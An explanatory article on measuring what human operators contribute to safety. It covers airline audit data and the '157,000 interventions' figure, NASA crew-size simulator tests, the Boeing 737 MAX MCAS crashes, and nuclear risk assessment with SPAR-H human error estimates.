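Observers in these audits record threats, errors and undesired aircraft states. A threat is a circumstance the crew has to manage, such as bad weather or a late change of runway. An error is something the crew does wrong, and an undesired aircraft state is a condition such as flying too fast or at the wrong altitude.

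The malfunction category of threats covers faults that the crew detects in the aircraft's systems, engines, flight controls or automation, as well as "MEL items with operational implications". The minimum equipment list (MEL) sets out what may be out of order when an aircraft departs, so a defect known before take-off can count in the same category as an engine failure.

The working group reported that malfunctions were a threat on 20% of flights, not that pilots intervened on 20%. It added that pilots regularly manage malfunctions with procedures and checklists, so pilots probably took some action on many of those 1,830 flights. It listed the types of malfunction it found in accidents and incidents, but did not break down the malfunctions on those flights by type or severity.

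Malfunctions also featured in over half of the 20 major incidents that the group reviewed and in 15% of the 26 accidents. The accident figure cannot be compared directly with the higher rate on ordinary flights, because accident investigators listed only malfunctions that they considered a factor, and the group had selected accidents that involved control of the flight path or the aircraft's energy. Even if a fair comparison showed a lower rate in accidents, it could mean either that most malfunctions are harmless or that crews are good at handling the dangerous ones.

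For pilots' own mistakes, the audits come closer to showing what would happen without a correction. Observers recorded errors in using the automation, such as entering the wrong altitude. Crews caught and acted on 52% of these errors before they had any consequences, while 37% were linked to a further error or an undesired aircraft state. If the two groups don't overlap, the remaining 11% were not corrected but did no harm.

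On that reading, 37 of every 48 uncorrected errors, or about 77%, had consequences. If the corrected errors were similar, about three in four corrections prevented a consequence, though possibly one as minor as a deviation in speed. That similarity is doubtful, because pilots may be more likely to notice serious mistakes, or just more visible ones. The 52% also covers only the crew's errors in operating the system, not the system's own errors. An equivalent calculation for malfunctions would require a comparison group of flights on which crews left similar malfunctions alone.

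The working group also examined over 2,200 written accounts from flights on which observers had rated the crew's use of automation as outstanding, marginal or poor. The analysts judged that the crew had avoided a potential adverse consequence in 58.7% of the cases rated outstanding during descent and landing, and in 34.5% of those during take-off and climb.

These judgements depend on what the observer thought worth writing down. Some observers called a crew outstanding merely for following standard procedures, which made the working group suspect that crews often fell short of them. The observers came from the airlines under audit, so their standards may also have varied between airlines.

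### From 20% to 157,000 interventions

*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) states that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every time a human error contributed to an accident. The article appeared in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union, but a NASA research team wrote the part with this number and called the calculation a "thought exercise". BALPA, the British pilots' union, attributes the number to "a NASA study" and replaces human error with pilot error, although human error also includes mistakes by controllers and mechanics.

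The article gives two inputs. Worldwide, jets completed about 629,000 successful flights for each accident between 2007 and 2016, and pilots managed malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. Multiplying these gives 125,800. The published result appears only after a further division by 0.8, the share of accidents often attributed to human error:

629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 157,250

The extra step is reasonable. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, one such accident occurs every 786,250 flights, and a fifth of those flights is 157,250. If human error contributed to 60% of accidents, the result would be about 210,000.

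The larger problem is that a malfunction managed by pilots would not necessarily have caused an accident. Others changed the wording when they reused the 20% figure. The working group had reported malfunctions as a threat, Holbrook and colleagues described them as "requiring flight crew intervention", and the magazine article said pilots intervened "to keep flights safe".

Counting prevented accidents requires knowing the share, *q*, of these malfunctions that would have ended in an accident if the pilots had not acted. Pilots prevented 157,250 × *q* accidents for each accident involving human error. The values of *q* below are invented for illustration.

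| Share of malfunctions that would have ended in an accident (*q*) | Accidents prevented per human-error accident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,573 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 |

Pilots would prevent as many accidents as human error contributes to if *q* were about 1 in 157,000. They could therefore prevent far more accidents than human error contributes to, even if almost all malfunctions were harmless. This favours the article's conclusion but does not establish the value of *q*.

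The value also depends on what would replace the pilots. The useful comparisons are between two pilots and one, or between a crew and an automated system built to deal with the same malfunction. Comparing a crew with nobody acting is not useful, because nobody proposes that and today's airliners need someone to fly them, so flights would end badly with or without a malfunction.

The calculation is also inconsistent because it counts every malfunction that pilots managed, however minor, but only those errors that contributed to an accident. Yet 63% of the automation errors in the audits were inconsequential. It would be fairer to compare all interventions with all errors, or accidents prevented with accidents caused.

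BALPA argues that the true rate of successful intervention is probably far higher, because the figure covers only malfunctions. In the audits, adverse weather was a threat on almost 60% of flights, and only one flight in ten followed the plan originally entered into its flight management computer. But counting responses to weather and route changes would increase the number of interventions without showing how many prevented an accident.

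### Successes that go unreported

Holbrook and colleagues studied what pilots do on uneventful flights. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine work. They sorted the answers by whether the pilot was anticipating a problem, monitoring for one, responding to it or learning from it.

Pilots described preparing an alternative plan before they needed one, listening for stress in other people's voices, and putting off a decision until they knew more. Some had told other pilots over a shared radio frequency that they had just struck a bird. The warning took up the crew's time but helped the aircraft behind them, so a measure confined to the crew's own flight would include the time spent but not the benefit to others.

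The interviews show what kinds of action occur but not how common they are, because the researchers did not ask about frequency and interviewed whoever was available and willing.

Such actions go unreported partly because pilots regard them as part of the job, and partly because reporting schemes are designed for problems. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives an average of 1,964 reports a week, but a pilot has little reason to file one about slowing down in good time.

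The study also looked for early adjustments in flight data. In one example the crew reset the selected speed during an approach, and in another they slowed the descent. Neither flight was too fast at 1,000 ft. The researchers plotted these actions against a "precursor score", which tracks warning signs of excessive speed. The examples show that flight recorders can capture preventive action, but the claim that the crew prevented excessive speed depends on the score accurately predicting what would have happened without their adjustments.

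Flight recordings, like the radar tracks of aircraft after a collision warning, don't show the crew's reasons. Holbrook and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, which found that 12.4% fully complied with the published arrival procedures. Compliance meant staying within 300 ft of the altitude limits and one mile of the route's centreline. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms or following a controller's instructions, so the remaining 87.6% is not a reliable override rate.

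Matching a pilot's account with the recording of the same flight would help. However, organisations that share safety data often remove the airline's name and the time of the flight to protect those involved, so researchers cannot reliably match accounts to recordings.

Holbrook and colleagues found that the lists analysts use to classify pilots' behaviour do not separate good behaviour from good outcomes. One list, for example, includes rejected take-offs among positive actions, although stopping is safer than continuing only in some circumstances. Crews may also take a needless risk and land safely, or act sensibly and still have an accident.

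An approach is unstabilised when the aircraft is outside set limits, for example for speed or rate of descent, and airlines generally tell crews to abandon such a landing and go around. In the audit data on unstabilised approaches, crews landed within all limits on 87%, landed safely but exceeded some limit on 10%, and went around on the other 3%. Of those go-arounds, 98% exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Judged by outcome alone, the crews who continued did better than those who went around. But a 97% rate of safe landings would be terrible if the other 3% were crashes rather than go-arounds, and the crews who continued could not have known that they would land safely.

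Some air traffic services already record good practice directly. In a survey used in Britain and Ireland, observers note what controllers do to keep a situation from becoming unsafe, such as how they scan and listen. The NASA team's 2024 article applies the same approach to new cockpit technology. Flights can succeed with a device that helps pilots or with one they have to work around, so an evaluation has to look at how the crew achieved the result.

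### The same failure with different crews

In a simulator, researchers can give several crews the same failure and change only who is in the cockpit. NASA and the FAA did this with 36 pilots from five airlines, in 18 crews. The crews flew from Denver to Albuquerque in a Boeing 737-800 simulator of the standard airlines use for training, with a live air traffic controller on the radio.

The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, both pilots were on duty. In the second, called reduced-crew operations, one pilot was resting when the failure occurred and returned later. In the third, a single pilot flew alone.

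Kramer and colleagues report the results for one of the six failures tested, a large leak in one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems. The leak began about five minutes before the planned descent. Warning lights came on and, if the autopilot on the affected side was in use, it disconnected. The pilots had to find and work through the right checklist, and later lower the landing gear by hand. Each arrangement had six runs.

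| | Two pilots | Reduced crew | Single pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to start the correct checklist | 0.9 minutes | About 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Runs with missed checklist items | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Runs in which the failure seriously distracted from flying | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Safe landings | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The difference in starting time was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003), but the experiment's design caused much of the delay for reduced crews. The researchers kept the resting pilot away for two minutes after the warning, and in five of the six runs the other pilot did not start the checklist alone. Allowing for those two minutes, reduced crews took about as long as two-pilot crews. Single pilots had to keep flying the aircraft while they found the checklist.

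The three groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to finish once they had started, but with six runs in each group, the experiment could have missed a substantial difference.

A second person might have caught what the two distracted pilots missed. One, a captain flying alone, selected the wrong autopilot mode while trying to hold his altitude and lost almost 2,000 ft in 20 seconds. The other, a first officer, was working on the checklist and not actively flying the aircraft. It descended 12,000 ft over almost ten minutes before he engaged the working autopilot. The descent was within his clearance, but he had not expected it.

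All 18 runs nevertheless ended in a safe landing, so the final outcome did not distinguish between the arrangements. This does not show that they were equally safe, because six safe landings out of six are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 39%. The pilots also knew the purpose of the experiment, which probably made them more alert to trouble than they would be on an ordinary flight.

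*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) reports NASA's findings from the whole experiment, which also included a fuel leak, a runaway rudder trim and unreliable airspeed readings. The airspeed failure differed from the hydraulic leak, which had its own warning lights and checklist. PARC/CAST warned that a faulty sensor can cause a cascade of misleading indications and lead pilots to respond wrongly. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes later made this danger widely known.

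Across the six failures, all crews and single pilots landed safely. Two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and accurately and followed the flight path more closely. The runaway rudder trim made the aircraft physically hard to control, and two pilots could share the effort. Single pilots had a significantly higher workload and dropped some tasks. Pilots made errors in every arrangement, and made more when alone than in reduced crews. NASA had not finished analysing the errors when it published these results.

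The participants rated flying alone as unacceptable even on a normal flight. They found reduced crews acceptable on normal flights but generally not after a failure. These ratings may reflect a loss of safety margin that would not show up in a count of safe landings. However, the participants were airline pilots, and smaller crews could eliminate airline pilots' jobs.

### The dispute over smaller crews

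Supporters of smaller crews point to lower costs and to the difficulty of recruiting and training enough pilots. Some expect machines to perform a pilot's tasks at least as well as people do. Some participants in NASA's experiment also acknowledged that letting one pilot rest during the cruise could reduce fatigue.

Holbrook and colleagues quote Uber, which was planning urban air taxis, as arguing that full autonomy is the safest goal because pilot error is a leading cause of deaths. They object that this ignores the accidents pilots prevent. They are right, but this doesn't show that pilots prevent more accidents than a well-designed automated system would.

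ALPA opposes any reduction in the number of pilots in the cockpit. It runs a campaign called "Safety Starts with Two" with the European Cockpit Association, IFALPA and three pilot alliances. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, said in 2024 that removing pilots from the flight deck "will increase risk to the public". Both sides have money at stake, since airlines would save on salaries and the union represents the pilots who earn them.

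A second pilot can take over if the first is incapacitated. Werfelman reports that NASA's researchers concluded neither reduced crews nor single pilots would be feasible without a reliable way to detect that the pilot flying is impaired. They called existing automation "strong, silent and yet brittle" and judged it inadequate for either arrangement.

The experiment used a present-day cockpit without new technology. It is therefore good evidence against removing a pilot from today's airliners, but weaker evidence against a cockpit redesigned for a single pilot. A direct test would give the same failures to two-pilot crews in today's cockpit and to single pilots in the redesigned one, and would include failures of the new automation. It could also include a trained person on the ground who helps by radio with checklists and communications, which some participants thought would make single-pilot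 flying more acceptable.

Estimating the effect on accidents would also require knowing how often each kind of failure occurs. Line operations safety audits could show this if the published results separated engine failures from defects that the crew knew about before departure.

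## The Boeing 737 MAX: repeated overrides that did not last

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a Boeing 737 MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that made the aircraft push its nose down. They switched off the motor responsible and landed. The next morning, another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, with the same fault, as flight 610. They repeatedly countered the nose-down movement for more than six minutes, then lost control and crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

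Both crews had the authority to override the automation, used it, and moved the control in the right direction. They therefore differ only on the last of the four questions about an operator's influence.

### How the nose-down function worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow (FAA, 2020). To correct this, Boeing added an automated system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

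MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and less at higher airspeeds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the full 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds.

A pilot could interrupt MCAS by using the electric trim switch on the control wheel to drive the stabiliser the other way. But releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, by up to another 2.5 degrees from wherever it then was. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would use the switch to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim, the stabiliser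 setting at which they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

Because the sensor always read too high, each override led to another nose-down command. If the pilot had left the trim switch alone, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser once and stopped.

Pilots had two ways to stop MCAS for longer. Extending the flaps disabled it, and a pair of cut-out switches between the seats removed power from the trim motor. After using the switches, pilots had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. Pulling back on the column normally stops nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had modified that protection so that MCAS could work while the pilot was pulling.

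### Two crews with the same fault

An engineer had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor in Denpasar on 28 October, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. On both flights the captain's column shook almost continuously to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes.

On the first flight, automatic nose-down trim and the crew's nose-up trim alternated until the aircraft passed about 10,000 ft, when the crew cut out the electric trim. Near 17,000 ft they turned it back on, the automatic trim resumed, and they cut it out again. They trimmed by hand until landing. *Indonesian aircraft missing off Jakarta*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes the preliminary accident report on what led to the cut-out. After three automatic movements, the first officer, who was flying, said the column was too heavy to hold back.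 The captain noticed that the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down whenever the first officer stopped trimming, and he then moved the cut-out switches.

On flight 610, MCAS first acted about two minutes after take-off, when the crew retracted the flaps. The captain countered it and called for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS for about two and a half minutes. There is no sign that the crew knew the flaps had this effect. They then retracted the flaps again, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed.

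From then until the recording ended 6 minutes and 27 seconds later, KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots. For most of that time the captain kept the trim between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, on a scale where one unit is one degree and 0 is fully nose-down. About a minute before the end, he asked the first officer to take over.

### What an override count would have recorded

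Sums of the entries in KNKT's timed log show how the last minute differed from the rest. They are approximate because the log lists 31 nose-up inputs, while the total was at least 34.

| Flight 610, after the final flap retraction | First 5½ minutes | Last minute |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS commands | 21 | 5 |
| Pilots' nose-up inputs | 26 | 5 |
| Total time MCAS trimmed nose-down | 96 s | 24 s |
| Total time pilots trimmed nose-up | 125 s | 10 s |
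| Trim position at the end | 5.4 units | near 0 |

If each MCAS command is counted as a case, the pilots of flight 610 trimmed against 25 of the 26, an override rate of 96%. The remaining command began about a second before the recording ended. Because the sensor was wrong throughout, every command was an error, so the crew scored almost perfectly on both override precision (100%) and catch rate (96%).

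The measures fail because they treat each case as a separate yes-or-no decision in which an override completely undoes the error, whereas trim accumulates. They count a one-second press of the trim switch the same as a nine-second press. In the last minute, MCAS and the pilots acted five times each, but the pilots trimmed for less than half as long as MCAS did. MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than they could. Early in the sequence, MCAS lowered the trim by about 1.5 units in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to raise it by 1.6.

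KNKT's summary of the recorder data for the first flight describes the trim inputs as repeated but doesn't count them. In a count of overrides, each use of the cut-out switches would add one, the same as a brief press of the trim switch. Once the switches had worked, the crew had nothing left to override, whereas a crew that never found them would keep adding to its count for as long as it kept control.

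### Persistence, remaining control and time to disconnect

The two flights differed most clearly in how long an override lasted. This persistence can be measured as the time from the end of the operator's action to the automation's next attempt to move the control. An override with the trim switch lasted about five seconds, while one with the cut-out switches lasted as long as the crew left them in the cut-out position.

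Whether an override lasts also depends on what the operator gives up. The cut-out disabled both MCAS and the pilots' own electric trim, so they had a reason to turn the power back on. The crew of the first flight did so once. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* says that this crew, too, disabled the electric trim and later re-engaged it, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The preliminary findings left it unclear why the crew re-engaged the trim, or whether they had been unable to turn the trim wheel by hand.

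The first Lion Air crew's solution did not carry over to the next flight either. After landing, the crew reported some of the faults, but not the shaking column or their use of the cut-out switches. The cockpit recording from flight 610 contains no discussion before departure of the aircraft's earlier problems.

A second measure is how much control the automation leaves the operator. The original MCAS limited the size of each command but not the total. If the pilot pressed the trim switch only briefly between them, three full-length commands could move the stabiliser from flight 610's take-off setting of 6.6 units to the end of its travel. In the flight's last minute, the trim fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units in about 47 seconds. The force on the first officer's column rose from 65 pounds to 82 and then 93. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for short two-handed efforts and 10 pounds for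 sustained ones. The first officer was still overriding MCAS, but by then the column could no longer make up for the stabiliser.

The third is whether the operator can identify the automation at fault and disconnect it in the time available. The crew of flight 610 had more than six minutes, enough time to move a switch, but they had not diagnosed the fault. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. Since the most prominent alerts concerned airspeed, the captain called for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The first officer took about a minute to find it, and the steps he read out dealt with the autopilot, thrust and pitch. Air traffic controllers kept interrupting with new headings.

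The division of work may also have mattered. On the first flight, the captain recognised the pattern while the first officer countered it, but on flight 610 the captain countered it himself while the first officer read.

The two Lion Air flights provide only one success and one failure. To measure properly whether crews can disconnect the trim in time, researchers would have to simulate the failure, with all its alerts, for many ordinary crews and compare the time each took to disconnect the trim with the time at which control was lost.

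### The dispute over the crew

Critics of the crew have a serious case. The website Code7700 describes the accident as apparently a simple case of runaway trim, for which pilots already had a checklist. The previous crew had used the cut-out switches successfully without knowing about MCAS. Assessors had repeatedly criticised the first officer's situational awareness and manual flying, and had told the captain to improve his crew coordination. In the last minute, the captain was talking to a controller and answered "it's ok" when the first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down.

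News reports on the same investigation emphasized different causes of the crash. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, lists pilot errors alongside design, certification and maintenance. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, describes Boeing as the catalyst among nine contributing factors. A wire report carried by Euronews (2019) says the aircraft crashed because no one had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction.

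The FAA at first concluded from the previous flight that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could deal with the failure using existing procedures. That flight was weak evidence about average crews because it involved only one crew, who had turned the faulty function back on during the flight, and the only other crew in the comparison had crashed. The FAA did order pilots to use a revised procedure in November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash.

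Investigators found in Boeing's engineering simulator that the aircraft stayed controllable as long as the crew countered MCAS with the trim switches, and that the runaway-stabiliser procedure solved the problem. When the simulator crew pressed the switches as briefly as the pilots did at the end of flight 610, they could not hold altitude. The participants were there to study that failure, so the tests show that a crew could have saved the aircraft, but not how many crews would have.

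The crew's performance probably explains much of why flight 610 crashed and the previous flight did not. But that is a poor defence of the design, because an airliner has to be safe with the pilots airlines employ, in the condition they are in when they fly. On flight 610, the captain had flu, and the first officer had received a call at four in the morning about a change to his schedule.

### Changing the assumption and the software

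Boeing had assumed that pilots would first pull back on the column and then trim out the force, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS*. The crew of flight 610 did roughly this for five and a half minutes. On average, they let each MCAS command run for 4.6 seconds and then trimmed against it for about 6. In the last minute, excluding the final command, which the end of the recording cut short, they let each one run for 5.8 seconds and trimmed for 2.5. Their reaction time changed much less than the amount they trimmed. Even the adequate responses only returned the aircraft to a state from which MCAS would act again.

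The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made recommendations to the FAA in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. In its announcement, the NTSB said that the pilots' responses in both accidents did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments. FAA guidance had allowed such assumptions without clear instructions on how to account for several alerts at once. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reported that the board's chairman stressed that the document did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. It therefore doesn't settle the dispute over the crew.

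The recommendations reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) include better ways to validate assumptions about pilots, and designs that limit the harm when pilots don't act as the manufacturer expects. HeraldNet reported a suggestion that tests include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

The FAA then changed its standard to require that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. A review against that standard found another possible but extremely remote failure, in the flight control computers, that had required timely action by the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts down erroneous trim commands.

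The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilot's trim switch no longer resets it. If the pilot interrupts it, it may resume after the pilot releases the switch, but its total movement cannot exceed the original allowance of up to 2.5 degrees. A further limit stops it while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. Boeing also wrote or revised eight procedures, and the FAA required new training, so pilots still help handle failures.

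The sensors on flight 610 differed by 21 degrees. With the revised software, the control column would still have shaken and the airspeed readings would still have conflicted, but MCAS would not have moved the stabiliser. The recorder would therefore have shown no overrides of MCAS, instead of at least 34.

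## Nuclear control rooms: how much risk an operator's action removes

Accidents that damage a reactor core are so rare that a plant can't measure its crew's contribution by counting them. Instead, nuclear engineers model the ways the core could be damaged, including through crew mistakes, and compare the risk of damage if the crew acts with the risk if it doesn't. This comparison is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model.

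Much of a plant's safety equipment starts automatically, so the default in an emergency is whatever that equipment does if the crew does nothing. The models mostly cover actions the crew must take because equipment has failed or because the designers left a step to people. In these cases, the crew is rarely correcting a wrong automatic response. At Three Mile Island, however, the crew overrode automatic equipment that was responding correctly.

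### From a failed pump to a damaged core

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with events that disturb the plant, such as the loss of the pumps that feed water to its steam generators. Analysts estimate how often each event happens, then work out which combinations of equipment and human failures would turn it into an accident. For each combination, they multiply the event's frequency by the probabilities of the failures, then add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per year of operating one reactor.

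The numbers in this example are invented. A plant loses its normal feedwater once in ten years on average. Backup pumps should start automatically, but they fail in 2 out of every 1,000 such events. The crew must then cool the core by hand, pumping water into the reactor and letting steam out through relief valves. This situation arises 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 times a year. If the crew fails in 1 case out of 100, this route causes core damage 0.000002 times a year. All routes that don't involve this action add 0.000008, for a total of 0.00001 a year, or one accident per 100,000 years.

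As a formula, the risk is

R(*p*) = *a* + *bp*

where *p* is the human error probability, the estimated chance that the crew fails at the required action. The constant *a* is the risk from accidents in which this action plays no part, and *b* is how often the plant needs the action to prevent core damage. In the illustration, *a* is 0.000008 and *b* is 0.0002 a year. These are easier to read as 8 and 200 per million years of operation, so R(0.01) = 8 + 200 × 0.01 = 10 per million years.

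Crediting an action means giving it a human error probability, *p*, below 1, so that the calculation allows for the chance that the crew succeeds. Without credit, *p* is 1 and the illustrated plant has a core damage frequency of 208 per million years. Credit lowers this to 10, so according to the model the crew's action prevents 198 core damage accidents per million years.

This is a large effect for an action needed once in 5,000 years, and no plant will ever have a log of such actions to check the figure against.

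### Estimating the chance that a crew fails

Risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a worksheet method called SPAR-H to estimate human error probabilities. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) divides the estimate into five steps.

The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting the instruments to deciding to act. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button or turning a dial. Most tasks include both, and an analyst who leaves out diagnosis must justify doing so.

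Next, the analyst rates eight influences on performance: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and how the plant organises its work. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for a nominal rating. The analyst should change a rating from nominal only if there is enough information to judge that influence and it significantly affects the crew's chance of failure.

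The third step is arithmetic. SPAR-H's starting value for action is 0.001, based on error rates for simple operations. Suppose that the starting value for diagnosis is 0.01, and that high stress and moderate complexity each have a multiplier of 2. Two analysts estimate the chance that the crew fails to start cooling by hand. Analyst A rates everything nominal. Analyst B thinks that high stress would affect both diagnosis and action, and that moderate complexity would affect diagnosis.

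| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04 |
| Action | 0.001 | 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 |
| Combined | 0.011 | 0.042 |

The combined value is the sum of the two parts minus their product. Subtracting the product avoids double-counting cases where the crew would fail at both, but it makes almost no difference with probabilities this small.

B's estimate is nearly four times A's, and the guidance partly supports both analysts. Its definition of high stress covers any "perceived threat that can result in significant health or financial consequences", which would include almost any accident that an analyst would model. But its nominal rating applies to situations that the crew expects, even if they cause some anxiety. Loss of feedwater could fit either rating, because it can destroy the plant but crews train for it.

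Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count the same difficulty twice. If a task takes longer because it is complex, the analyst should normally penalise either the complexity or the shortage of time. Poor ratings can also push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H then uses a correction:

*p* = *ns* / (*n*(*s* − 1) + 1)

Here *n* is the starting value and *s* is the product of the multipliers. With *n* = 0.01 and *s* = 200, simple multiplication gives 2, while the correction gives 0.67.

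The fourth step allows for dependence, meaning that failing one task changes the chance of failing another. Suppose two tasks each have an error probability of 0.01, and completing either one would save the core. If the failures are independent, the probability that the crew fails both is 0.0001. If a crew that fails the first task has a 0.5 probability of failing the second, the probability of failing both is 0.005, fifty times as high.

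Whaley and colleagues treat dependence between separate tasks as the exception. They expect it mainly when a crew's misunderstanding of the situation persists and causes several actions to fail. New information, such as an alarm that doesn't fit the crew's explanation, can end this dependence.

The last step sets a lower limit of 0.00001 on any single human error probability. Whaley and colleagues explain the limit using heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one per million hours. If an analyst estimates that an operator will fail once in a million attempts, the chance that he dies of a heart attack is no longer negligible. The example gives a reason to doubt very small estimates, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be, especially since a control room has more than one operator.

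The NRC also has a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, which breaks a human action into five functions: detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and coordinating between teams. According to the NRC, analysts identify how each function can fail and which conditions influence failure, and software calculates the probability. This shows more clearly where a crew might go wrong, but analysts still have to judge how strongly each condition matters. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to review the technical basis for how the method adjusts probabilities for these conditions, using published research and interviews with developers of such methods.

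### Time available and time required

Even with the right training, controls and instructions, an operator can't help if the action takes longer than the time available. The time margin is the time available minus the time required. Suppose the crew has 40 minutes from the first alarm to start cooling by hand. The average crew needs 20 minutes to diagnose the problem and 10 minutes to act, so the margin is 10 minutes.

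SPAR-H sorts such cases into five ratings, from inadequate time, where the margin is negative, to expansive time, where the margin exceeds the time required. Analysts first set aside enough time for the action and assign the rest to diagnosis. In the example, this leaves 30 minutes for a diagnosis that takes 20. The rating is nominal because "extra time" for diagnosis requires more than 30 minutes.

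One more minute would count as extra time. If extra time has a multiplier of 0.1, the diagnosis part drops from 0.01 to 0.001 and the combined probability from 0.011 to 0.002. Nobody can predict to the nearest minute how much time a crew will need, and Whaley and colleagues caution analysts against estimates precise enough to produce such jumps.

Regulators and designers also use time as a pass-or-fail test, without converting it to a probability. NUREG-1852, the NRC's guidance on manual actions during fires, defines an action as feasible if the crew can complete it in the time available, and as reliable if there is also enough margin for conditions that a demonstration may not reproduce, such as smoke or a slower crew. ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American industry standard for plant design, sets criteria for how much time the crew must have to act if the plant's safety analysis is to rely on them.

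The required time must include noticing the problem, gathering information, getting any permission needed, reaching the controls and operating them. A walk-through in which the operators already know what has failed, as in Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX, measures only part of that time.

### Two measures of importance

Analysts use two ratios to describe how much an action matters. The first, risk achievement worth, compares the risk if the crew always fails with the risk as estimated:

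R(1) / R(*p*) = 208 / 10 = 20.8

In the illustration, core damage would be 20.8 times as frequent if the crew never managed to start cooling by hand. This number measures how heavily the plant relies on the action, not how likely the crew is to fail.

The second ratio, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of the estimated risk that comes from accidents in which the crew fails at the action:

(R(*p*) − R(0)) / R(*p*) = (10 − 8) / 10 = 0.2

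A perfect crew would therefore reduce the core damage frequency by 20%. This is the largest reduction possible from making the crew more reliable, for example through training or better instruments.

Both ratios depend on *p*, which is an estimate. The table varies only *p* in the illustration and gives frequencies per million years.

| Human error probability | Core damage frequency | Risk removed by the action | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
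|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.2 | 199.8 | 25.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 198 | 20.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 16 | 192 | 13.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 180 | 7.4 | 0.71 |
| 1 (no credit) | 208 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Analysts A and B would agree to within a few per cent on how much risk this action removes, even though they would disagree about whether it accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk or half of it. The amount removed is R(1) − R(*p*), or *b*(1 − *p*), which barely changes as long as *p* is small.

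The risk the crew removes is proportional to *b*. If the plant bought backup pumps that failed a tenth as often, the same crew, performing just as well, would remove a tenth as much risk. The calculation therefore measures the crew's value to a particular plant rather than the crew's skill.

An analyst also cannot add up the values of separate actions to find the value of the whole crew. Suppose the crew had two independent ways to save the core in the illustrated accident, each with an error probability of 0.01. The accident's frequency would then be 200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 per million years. Without one of them it would be 2, so each action seems to remove about 2 accidents per million years. Without both it would be 200, so together they remove almost 200.

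### Which actions get a close review

When a US nuclear plant wants to change what its operators do, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must decide how closely to examine the change. *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764, 2007) sets out three levels of review. Level I covers most aspects of the job, including staffing, procedures, training, the controls and tests of whether people can perform the action. Level II covers similar topics in less detail, and Level III involves little or no review.

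When a plant submits a risk calculation, NRC staff first consider how much the whole change would increase the core damage frequency. They also consider the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material, for which the limits are generally ten times lower. They then calculate both importance measures for the human action and compare them with curves on a chart. If the two measures lead to different levels of review, the stricter level applies.

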